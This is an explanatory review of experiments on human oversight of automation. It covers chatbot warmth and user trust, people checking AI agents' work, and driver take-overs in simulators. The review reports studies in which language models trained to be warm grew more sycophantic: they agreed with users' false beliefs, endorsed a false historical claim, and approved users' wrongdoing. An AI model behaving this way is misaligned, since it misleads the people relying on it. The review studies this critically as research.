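In the first experiment, people in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria gave the same chatbot an average human-likeness score of 3.98 out of 5, while people in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States gave it 3.29. In the second, Brazilians reported more trust in the more human-like chatbots, were keener to use them again and more inclined to see them as friends. Japanese participants had less trust in the version with the human name, emoji and informal tone but without the extra warmth, and were less willing to use it again. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people who are familiar with human-like machines may be quicker to notice when one seems fake.

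These national differences are tentative, and the researchers call the country results exploratory. Each version had only about 100 users per country. The researchers also compared three versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of those 108 comparisons would look significant even if the design had no effect. The combined design significantly increased human-likeness in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan, yet the researchers write in their summary that the human-like design reliably increased anthropomorphism in all the countries.

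Still, an average near zero can hide effects that cancel out. A company that tests a new personality only on Americans can't assume that Japanese users will respond the same way.

### What people do when the chatbot is wrong

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's warmth makes people accept its errors. The study gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the greatest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the answers were wrong.

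Some participants saw neutral answers, while others saw warm versions of the same answers that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and closed with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. All participants could ask the chatbot more questions, click a button for a Google search or consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

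People agreed with wrong answers more often when they came from the warm chatbot than from the neutral one, with roughly double the odds (log-odds 0.72, *p* = 0.030). Someone with a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have a 58% chance with the warm one. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from an increase in the odds of less than 10% to a nearly fourfold increase.

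Warmth did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers people gave when the chatbot was wrong (*p* = 0.347). It may still have swayed some people who would have been wrong anyway, because each question had four options and someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could choose another wrong one.

It is also unclear whether warmth made people gullible or just more likely to agree with the chatbot. When the chatbot was right, warmth raised the log-odds of agreeing by 0.66, almost as much as when it was wrong, though this narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues stress the effect on wrong answers, but their figures look more like a general increase in agreement, which would help users when the chatbot is right and hurt them when it is wrong.

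Participants could check answers on ordinary web pages, but those who opened more of these pages were no more accurate. This may be partly because the researchers chose wrong answers that were common in search results. They also acknowledge that sources disagree on one question, about the first country to recognize internet access as a basic human right. Checking seems to have been more of a personal habit than a response to doubtful answers, since 82 of the 199 participants opened ordinary pages for all six questions and 63 for none.

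Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people looked for other evidence, but it may have led them to give the chatbot more credit when sources conflicted. It therefore seems to affect diagnosis more than noticing, two of the stages a person goes through in stopping a faulty system. Few people were aware of this. Only seven mentioned warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of them saw it as a drawback.

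### When warmth backfires

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) got a very different result in a second experiment, reported in *Personalized to Persuade*. They asked 407 people in Britain to consider an invented city, Harborview, that was planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again.

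All the assistants used the same arguments. Some added praise and emojis, some explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job or hobbies, some did both, and the plain version did neither. The plain version lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding only praise and emojis, or only personal analogies, made the assistant about seven points less persuasive on a scale of 0 to 100. Adding both made it about four points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance.

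The assistant's style hardly affected people's decisions. In every version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. That is a lot of influence for an assistant with no special charm, but the experiment had no group that reconsidered the budget without talking to an assistant. Some people may change their minds just because they are asked twice.

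Praise and emojis raised agreement in one experiment but lowered persuasion in the other. Yazan and colleagues suggest that in a serious discussion of public money, praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, and emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. The analogies also made its answers longer without adding evidence. The researchers didn't test these explanations. Neither the experts nor the assistant was right or wrong about Harborview, so the experiment measured how easily people defer to an assistant, not over-reliance in the strict sense.

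### Training a model to be warm

Yazan and colleagues changed the style of the answers but kept the content the same. A company that trains its chatbot to be warmer may change the content too.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on GPT-4o and four models whose weights anyone can download. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, had GPT-4o rewrite each in a warmer style without changing its meaning, and trained all five models on the rewritten replies. They then asked the original and warm versions questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

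The warm versions' error rates were an average of 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the original models. The increase was 8.6 points for medical questions, 8.4 for common misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the model and the test, so the average relative increase was about 60%.

In their abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues give the increase in error rate as 10 to 30 points. None of the four tests had an average increase that large, so the range is best read as describing the worse cases. The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), restates this as "up to 30% less accurate", which is a different quantity. A model whose error rate rises from 20% to 27% makes 35% more mistakes but gives only about 9% fewer correct answers.

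The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness to the question, and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

The gap was also large, at 11 points, when users stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Researchers call a model's tendency to go along with its users sycophancy. In one example from the press release, a user said that Hitler escaped to Argentina and asked whether this was true. The original model answered no, while the warm one called the matter an "intriguing piece of history" and said that declassified American documents supported the idea.

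#### Was warmth the cause?

Retraining can damage a model in ways unrelated to its tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations for the warm models' errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against the originals' 877, and short answers tended to contain more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the gap in error rates only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

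In the most telling control, the researchers used the same conversations to train three of the models to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. Changes in error rates ranged from a three-point rise to a 13-point fall, depending on the model and test. If retraining itself had made the warm models less accurate, it should have done the same to the cold ones. The researchers acknowledge that cold and warm replies may differ in more than warmth, but it's hard to see what else would explain such a consistent pattern.

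Instructing a model to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn the connection from people, who often soften or avoid unwelcome truths when they want to be kind. Better training might break it, for instance by using examples of skilled therapists who disagree warmly. All five models date from 2024, and companies may train their assistants in more sophisticated ways, so the size of the effect in today's products is uncertain.

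### Flattery earns trust

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied a broader kind of sycophancy, in which a model approves of what the user has done. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. One set of questions came from an internet forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the cases where the forum had decided the writer was wrong.

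Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how this affects people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in such a dispute and read an AI's response. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering or a critical chatbot over eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated their own behaviour as 25% more right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

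Across the two experiments, participants also trusted the flattering chatbot's abilities 6% to 8% more and its morals 6% to 9% more. They were 13% more inclined to use it again. They described it as objective and fair about as often as the critical chatbot, which suggests that many did not recognize the flattery.

These comparisons have no neutral condition. In the live experiment, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Part of the difference in trust may therefore come from people's dislike of the critical chatbot. An even-handed chatbot might have earned as much trust as the flattering one.

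The experiment with imagined disputes also varied the chatbot's style. A friendly style ("Hey there", "I'm here for you") did not change how people judged the dispute, but it did affect their moral trust in the chatbot, mainly when the chatbot disagreed with them. People's judgment of their own conduct depended instead on whether the chatbot agreed with them.

Together with Ibrahim and colleagues' results, this suggests that warmth increases trust indirectly. Training a model to be warm makes it agree more, and people trust a model that agrees with them. An experiment that only adds emojis to a fixed answer would not detect this effect.

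### How errors and acceptance combine

A wrong answer does harm only if somebody accepts it. The chance of this is

P(accepted error) = P(error) × P(acceptance given error)

The expected harm per answer is the probability that the answer is wrong, times the probability that the user accepts the error, times the average harm from an accepted error. Ibrahim and colleagues measured a change in the first factor, and Yazan and colleagues' quiz measured a change in the second. Because the factors multiply, a design that raises both increases expected harm by more than the sum of the two separate effects.

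Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions. The neutral version is wrong 10% of the time, and users accept 40% of its wrong answers. The warm version is wrong 17% of the time, and users accept 60% of those errors. These figures are invented, but the increases are about the size those experiments found.

| Version | Wrong answers | Share of these that users accept | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
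| Neutral | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| More errors only | 170 | 40% | 68 |
| More acceptance only | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Warm (both) | 170 | 60% | 102 |

On their own, the extra errors would add 28 accepted mistakes and the extra acceptance would add 20, for a total of 48. Together they add 62. The other 14 are new errors that users would have caught if the assistant had sounded neutral.

Warmth may also help people accept right answers. Suppose users accept 80% of the neutral version's right answers and 90% of the warm version's. They then accept 720 right answers from the neutral version (80% of 900) and 747 from the warm one (90% of 830). With the warm version, they accept 27 more right answers but also 62 more wrong ones, so it is better only if accepting a right answer does more than twice as much good as accepting a wrong one does harm. That could be true of a quiz, but it's unlikely for medical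 advice.

None of these experiments measured both factors in the same assistant, so the combined effect is still a calculation. The real figure could be worse, because in many of their extra errors the warm models agreed with a user's false belief, and users who hear their own opinion repeated have little reason to check it. On the other hand, people who use an assistant for months may learn that it flatters them.

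### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in their stakes. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants chatted about everyday subjects, and no real lives were at risk in the Harborview scenario. Even the quiz paid only ten pence a question for accuracy, so participants had little reason to check carefully. People may be more careful with their own savings or health, but they may also be frightened or upset, and Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did worst in the sadness condition.

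Perceived competence explains more of the pattern. Speech raised accuracy ratings in Cohn and colleagues' experiment. The names, emojis and small talk in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment changed neither competence ratings nor trust. In the flood-barrier experiment, participants' trust in the assistant's competence predicted whether they followed it, while emotional trust did not. Human-like cues may therefore increase reliance mainly when they also make an assistant seem more capable. This is still a hypothesis, because none of these researchers varied warmth and apparent competence separately and then counted how many errors participants accepted. The quiz also fits it poorly, because a phrase like "Amazing question!" does little to suggest expertise.

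Another likely reason for the small effects is that the assistants differed too little in warmth. Participants rated the neutral chatbot in the quiz 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7, and the neutral assistants in the flood-barrier experiment scored 4.5. Researchers who try to compare a warm assistant with a cold one may therefore be comparing two warm assistants. Such experiments can measure the effect of adding a few cues such as emojis, but not the effect of fluent conversation.

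Nearly all the recent experiments used text. Cohn and colleagues' results suggest that a voice may be a stronger cue, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to voice assistants or robots.

The experiments were also short, usually a single session of less than an hour, while people may use the same assistant every day for years. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) surveyed 173 people for *Personality over Precision* and found that daily ChatGPT users trusted it more and saw it as more human-like than less frequent users did. As with Alexa's users, frequent use could lead people to see the assistant this way, or people who already see it this way could use it more. To find out, researchers would have to assign people to warm and neutral assistants for months and plant occasional errors.

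## Experiments on people checking the work of AI agents

A person who reviews an AI agent's finished work often has minutes rather than seconds to find a mistake, so slow reactions can't explain what they miss. They may have failed to look, not known what to look for, misread what they found, or thought that checking was somebody else's job. Two experiments from 2026 help separate these causes. In one, managers reviewed documents, and in the other, programmers reviewed code. In both, researchers planted errors in the finished work and counted how many people caught them.

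### Documents from an "AI employee"

Some companies now give AI agents names, job titles and a place on the organization chart. Emma Wiles, who studies AI and work at Boston University, and three researchers from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tested whether calling an agent an employee changes how carefully managers check its work. Across all the managers they tested, the label made no statistically significant difference, according to Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an account published by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

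The researchers recruited 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance from the United States, Canada and the European Union. They gave each person five documents, such as job descriptions or budgets, with built-in errors, and 20 minutes to review as many as possible. Only the stated author varied. The researchers told one group that an AI tool had produced the documents, another that the author was "ALEX-3", an AI employee under their supervision, and a third that the author was Alex, a human employee under their supervision. The final analysis covered 813 people.

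The label did seem to matter to managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organization charts, who made up 23% of the people surveyed. According to the researchers' abstract for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026), managers in this group who thought an AI employee had written the documents caught 16% fewer errors than those who thought an AI tool had, and made 44% more requests for somebody else to review the work. They also held themselves less accountable for errors and the AI more accountable. *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Heil's blog post about a later version of the paper, puts these shifts at about nine and eight percentage points, respectively. The abstract reports little evidence of any effect at other companies.

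Several accounts don't mention that this effect applies only to a subgroup. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) states simply that managers found 18% fewer errors when the researchers called the AI an employee. O'Donnell (2026) does the same in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* and concludes that a name matters "a lot", although it hardly mattered for most of the managers in the experiment.

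### Responsibility as well as trust

*The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) reports Wiles's explanation that the managers no longer saw the errors as theirs to find. Someone who drafts an email with ChatGPT knows that their own name will be at the bottom, but someone who supervises an AI employee can blame the employee or whoever decided to hire it. One manager told the researchers that when their company's agent Kevin gets something wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake. The simplest explanation would be over-trust, with managers crediting an AI employee with more skill than an AI tool, but managers who trusted the work more should have asked for fewer second reviews, and these managers asked for more.

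This suggests that giving an AI agent a name and a job title might weaken checking by making it less clear who is responsible, even if nobody thinks the system is any better than before. The usual explanation, that human-like cues increase trust and trust increases reliance, leaves out this possibility.

Human-likeness alone can't be the cause, because managers checked most carefully when they thought a human had written the documents. Wiles suggests that managers expect to answer for a human subordinate's mistakes and for their own use of a tool, but have no settled expectation about an AI employee. The label also combined a name, a job and a place under the manager's supervision, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Giving a chatbot a friendly name without a job might not have the same effect.

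### How far to trust the subgroup result

If 23% of the 813 people in the analysis worked at companies with AI on the chart, the subgroup had about 187 members, or roughly 62 for each of the three labels. A comparison of two groups of 62 has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference is at least about half a standard deviation. Comparing two of the full groups, with about 271 people each, would give the same chance of detecting a difference half that size. An estimate from the subgroup is therefore imprecise, and it is more likely to attract attention if chance has made it too large.

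The choice of this subgroup is also a concern because, as with the country results for human-like chatbots, a few of many comparisons will look significant by chance. Heil notes that the split by organization chart was not the main one the researchers had registered in advance, and that some estimates are noisy. The public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), shows that they balanced the three groups by field, how often people reviewed others' work and how much they used AI, but not by whether their company had AI on its chart. Assignment was still random, so the comparison is fair on average, but chance differences between people can matter in groups this small.

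The subgroup result is consistent with the lack of an overall effect. If the label cut error detection by 16% among 23% of managers and had no effect on the rest, the average fall would be under 4%, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The pattern also makes sense, since managers who feel less responsible would probably check less and pass more on. But all these measures come from the same small group of people, so they are not independent confirmations.

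Even if the effect is real, the organization chart may not be what causes it. The researchers randomly assigned the labels on the documents, but not which companies listed agents on their charts. Companies that do so probably differ from others in many ways, such as how long their managers have worked with agents and how clearly they say who answers for mistakes. Taking the agents off the charts might change nothing. To find out, a company would have to add agents to the charts of randomly chosen departments and compare how well managers in those departments and the others catch errors. Until somebody does this or repeats the experiment with enough people from companies that list agents on their charts, the result is best treated as a plausible warning.

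### Passing the work to somebody else

Asking for another review isn't necessarily a failure, and it could make up for a weaker first check. Suppose the documents contain 100 errors and a manager who thinks an AI tool wrote them catches 50. A fall of 16% would leave a manager of an AI employee catching 42. Heil reports that the share asking for another review rose from a baseline of 50% by 22 points, to 72%. If second reviewers catch half of the errors that remain in the work they receive, the total caught is about 63 in both cases:

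- AI tool: 50 + (0.5 × 50 × 0.5) = 62.5
- AI employee: 42 + (0.72 × 58 × 0.5) = 62.9

If second reviewers catch only a quarter of the remaining errors, the totals are about 56 and 52, so the AI employee's errors are more likely to survive. The experiment doesn't show which is closer to the truth, because the researchers did not observe any later review or the final quality of the work.

A second review also takes someone's time. According to Krass, 98% of managers in the control group asked for another review when it cost nothing, but only 45% did when it was costly. A company that relies on second reviews to catch what managers miss may find that managers stop asking for them when everyone is busy.

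### Programmers and hidden defects

The second experiment gave people more ways to check the agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least the basics of the programming language Python to write six short programs with a coding agent's help, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one program correctly, one with a visible failure and one with a silent defect.

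A program with a visible failure failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed out the problem. A program with a silent defect passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements. In a billing task, for example, the agent's program was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's total but ignored them. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

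Everyone had to pass the automatic check before moving on, but the researchers had warned them that it covered only basic functions. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they decided when a program was finished.

In the first round, participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 programs (28%). The researchers then showed them how their programs had done, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35 (51%). Over both rounds, they handed in 43 programs that still had the defect. For 34 of these, they had rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at four or five out of five.

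Participants were almost as confident about the programs they had failed to fix as about those they had fixed. Their confidence also barely fell after they saw their first results, from an average of 4.17 to 4.09 on the programs with silent defects. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. This held mainly when researchers compared the same person's ratings across programs. People who generally claimed to be thorough were not necessarily more thorough than others. A manager who wants to know whether a colleague has checked an agent's work may therefore learn more by asking if they checked it more carefully than usual than by asking if they are sure it's right.

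#### Time and skill

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on programs in which they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time must have been spent on repairs, so the gap overstates the benefit of checking slowly. People who missed defects chose to stop sooner, which shows that lack of time was not the main obstacle.

Stopping sooner can be reasonable when an uncaught error would do little harm. In this experiment, though, most of the people who missed a defect thought they had met every requirement, so they weren't knowingly accepting the risk.

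More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so people apparently don't learn to check agents' work just by often handing them tasks. They could even get worse at checking if delegating erodes their programming skill, as would follow from Bainbridge's argument about automation. One of 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before the experiment felt that their coding was getting "rusty".

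### Looking in the wrong place

To find out where checking failed, Dissanayake and colleagues traced what each person did with each silent defect, using logs, messages to the agent and the tests people ran. The table shows how many programs reached each stage.

| Stage | Round 1 (36 programs) | Round 2 (35 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| The person did more than the compulsory check | 33 | 32 |
| They examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
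| They produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| They recognized the defect | 11 | 19 |
| They fixed it | 9 | 17 |

(Participants fixed one more defect in each round without going through all these stages.)

Simple inattention explains few of the misses. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the compulsory check, but often they reran an example they already had or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. If the agent has misunderstood the task, its own check may well repeat the misunderstanding. One participant who did better noticed that the supplied example didn't test the requirement that the program ignore capital letters. They wrote a test for it, and the program failed.

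In five cases, people produced output that exposed the defect but did not realize what it meant. The radiologists failed in the same way when they accepted wrong suggestions with the mammogram in front of them. Under the model of how people stop a faulty system, most of the misses were failures to notice a problem because the person had not looked in the right place, and a few were failures of diagnosis.

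In the second round, people were better at recognizing and fixing defects when they checked the agent's work. Both improvements were statistically significant, but the increase in task-specific checks was not. The improvements may have come from feedback on their earlier programs or from practice with the agent.

Oversight was also hard to measure from the outside. When people caught a silent defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% when they missed it. Typing speed and the distance they moved the cursor did not distinguish catches from misses. Gaze data from smart glasses and heart rate and breathing data from watches did not reliably do so either. A company that counts clicks or comments as proof that its staff are reviewing an agent's work could reward people who miss defects.

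### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues found no overall benefit from seeing an agent fail, although several participants said in interviews that it made them more careful with the agent's next piece of work. People caught 39% of silent defects that came before the round's visible failure and 40% of those that came after it. The comparison is imperfect because everybody had already seen a visible failure in the first round before starting the second.

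Timing seemed to matter. People fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after the visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent completed one correct program in between. If this is right, a single success is enough to undo the caution that a failure produces, which fits older research on complacency.

However, these numbers are too small to rely on. The 11 programs came from only six people, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty: participants fixed 8% in one task and 75% in another. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the task, but it was only barely significant in their main test (*p* = 0.046). If the six people had fixed one more defect, a simpler comparison of the two proportions would no longer have been significant. The published figures are also inconsistent by one fix, since a 40% success rate on 35 programs is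 14 fixes, but 12 and 1 add up to 13. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

This experiment would be worth repeating with more people because, if caution lasts for only one task after a failure, a company can't count on that failure to keep its staff alert a month later.

### Agents that use web pages and other software

Users can read and test the program a coding agent writes, but an agent that books a hotel or fills in a form may leave only a confirmation page. If a false warning that only one room was left led the agent to book a worse hotel, the confirmation would look normal. To find out, the user would have to watch the agent at the right moment or retrace its steps, and then recognize the warning as a trick. Checking only the result, as many of the programmers did, would probably be even less effective for these agents.

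*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collects users' reports of agents that did not carry out delegated work as expected, and sorts the failures into types. In an accompanying study, people considered scenarios based on such failures and expected the more severe ones to be harder to notice. A user who feels able to spot an agent's everyday mistakes may therefore still miss the most serious ones.

These were expectations, which can differ widely from what people actually catch. The crews and instructors at the LaSalle nuclear plant could not predict which problems would take longest to diagnose, and the programmers' confidence did not reliably indicate whether their code was right. Memory is also unreliable. The people in *Babysitting AI Agents* needed prompting to recall the full range of failures they had experienced, so a survey that simply asks users what has gone wrong will probably miss many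 failures, and no survey can count those that users never noticed.

A better test would have people supervise an agent on realistic websites, some of them manipulative. It would record what they notice and how long they take to step in. Without the timing, a researcher can't tell whether someone spotted a trick before or after the agent paid.

### Stakes, habit and teamwork

Neither the managers nor the programmers had much to lose. One programmer said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would have checked more if the work had been serious. Many people interviewed before the experiment also said they adjusted their effort to the importance of the task. For this reason, professionals whose own customers or salaries depend on the result may do better than the participants did.

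The programmers also had more reason than usual to be suspicious. Two of every three programs were wrong at first, and after seeing the first round's results, one participant concluded there "might be a trap in the questions". A good agent in ordinary use fails much less often. Since rare faults are easier to miss, programmers might catch a smaller share of silent defects at work than in the laboratory.

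People could catch even fewer errors after months of successful use. One interviewee at first examined an AI system's work but then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. A third knew that accepting unread work was a bad idea and blamed a lack of discipline. Neither experiment lasted long enough to measure how fast such habits form. A company could measure this by planting harmless errors in its agents' work at intervals and tracking the share that staff catch over a year.

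Both experiments tested people working alone, whereas software companies often have a second programmer review important code. A second reviewer helps less with hard defects, where help is most needed. If two people work independently and each has a 75% chance of catching an easy defect, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them will. If each has an 8% chance of catching a hard one, the chance rises only to 15%. These figures also assume that both people check properly. If they behave like the managers at companies with AI employees, the first reviewer may check less because a second is coming, and the second may assume that the first has already done the work.

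## Simulator studies of people taking back control

When an automated car meets something it can't handle, the driver has only seconds to take over, less time than the managers and programmers had to review an AI agent's work. Researchers have timed these takeovers in well over a hundred experiments.

In the standard experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the simulated car steers and controls its own speed. The volunteer does something else, such as reading or playing a game on a phone, until an alarm signals them to take over, often because a crash is blocking the lane ahead. Researchers record when the person looks at the road, when their hands reach the wheel and when they first steer or brake. Many researchers count the take-over as complete once the driver has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down.

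*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes a typical simulator study from Delft University of Technology. Each participant took over nine times, in different traffic and with different side tasks. The alarm sounded 30 to 60 seconds into each session, seven seconds before the car would have run into a crash ahead. Participants were told to take over immediately, change lanes to avoid the crash and then hand control back to the car.

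### Average take-over times

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They collected 520 average take-over times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions, and the mean of these was 2.72 seconds. In that time, a car at 120 km/h would travel about 90 metres before the driver first steered or braked.

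Average take-over times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Much of this variation reflects how much time drivers had to respond. The highest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. The mean was 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations, such as a collision less than eight seconds away, and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Drivers with time to spare use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat, so take-over time measures how quickly people choose to respond as well as how quickly they can. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, even though older people have slower reactions.

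The table shows how much various conditions changed the average when researchers compared them within the same study.

| Condition | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed before the alarm | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic on the road | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Looking at a task that leaves the hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
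| Being able to anticipate the alarm | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Having an alarm at all | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |
| An alarm with sound or vibration instead of only a visual one | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies, so they are less certain than the rest.

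At 120 km/h, the delay from holding a phone adds about 44 metres to the distance travelled. The delay is partly physical, because moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than perceiving and understanding the alarm. That physical part wouldn't apply to someone supervising an AI agent with their hands already on the keyboard. The benefits of practice and audible alarms are more likely to carry over.

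### The slowest drivers

Most drivers take over within a few seconds, but a small number need much longer. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and warned that a time budget based on the average can leave these drivers too little time. In one experiment they discuss, the median take-over time was 3.5 seconds, but the slowest driver took 6.7 seconds.

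Suppose 95 of 100 drivers take back control in 2.4 seconds and the other five take nine seconds. The average is 2.73 seconds, well within a time budget of seven seconds, but five drivers crash. If a better alarm made the 95 faster drivers half a second quicker, the average would fall to about 2.3 seconds and the same five would still crash. A company that judged the alarm by the average would think it had made the car safer.

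Published average take-over times can also leave out the worst cases, the participants who never respond. Zhang and colleagues note that the averages exclude these participants because they have no take-over time. The reported figures are therefore too optimistic.

The average take-over time gives some information about slow drivers, because conditions that slow the typical driver also tend to increase the variation between drivers. Across the studies, average take-over times had a correlation of 0.82 with their standard deviations. But Zhang and colleagues caution against using their results to set a safe time budget, because a crash may depend on a very rare case, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

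### Regaining good control

Drivers may still steer badly after they start steering again. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering after automation switched off, long enough for a car at 120 km/h to travel more than a kilometre. A quick response can also be a bad sign, since several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed found that drivers with little time to respond braked or swerved dangerously hard.

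Designers therefore need to allow more than the take-over time. Liang and colleagues compared take-over times with recommended time budgets in ten studies. Drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to respond, and the recommended budgets left them another 6.00 seconds to deal with the situation. However, in eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one that study's researchers had tested, so the six-second margin partly reflects which budgets they chose to test. If the budget is very long, drivers may also mistake the early request for a false alarm.

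Recordings from real roads also show danger continuing after the driver responds. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied cars that drive themselves under the driver's constant supervision. They analysed 6,206 take-overs, excluding those made only to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. Their main measure was time to collision, the time until the car would hit the one in front if neither changed speed.

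In 2,031 of these take-overs, the car was still closing on the one in front when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the closing conflicts took more than about two seconds to resolve, and about a quarter took more than five.

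A car that is closing on another keeps closing until braking takes effect, so this doesn't mean that the drivers responded badly. But a driver who takes over with one second left may be too late. The recordings include only take-overs that happened, so they can't show how often drivers should have taken over but failed to notice the danger.

### More automation and harder failures

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people perform a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. When the program failed, lower awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions. The loss of awareness depended on how much control people had kept while the program was working.

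In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Linda Onnasch and colleagues analyzed 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between the degree of automation and how well people did. More automation tended to improve performance while the automation worked (average correlation 0.51) but worsen it when the automation failed and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34). It also tended to reduce people's awareness of the situation (−0.29).

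The trade-off looked much sharper in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose what to do. The average correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, but the second figure is weak evidence because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. If it holds, it would be worrying for AI agents, which choose their own actions and carry them out.

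The method also recorded only whether a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was, so a designer can't use it to estimate how much worse people will do after a failure. Participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use such data to predict performance with any reasonably complex system. The general direction of the results is plausible and fits Bainbridge's argument about lost practice, but these experiments are too few and too simple to identify a safe amount of automation.

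### Surprise

Aviation researchers distinguish startle, a brief reflex to something sudden such as a loud noise, from surprise, which occurs when events don't match a person's expectations. Surprise matters more for diagnosis because the person first has to give up a wrong idea of what is happening.

Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly, but they usually know which one is coming. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies in a flight simulator, both as presented in training and unexpectedly. The pilots responded correctly and similarly when the emergencies came as they did in training. When the emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly. The pilots knew the procedures, but practice had not taught them to recognize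 when a procedure was needed.

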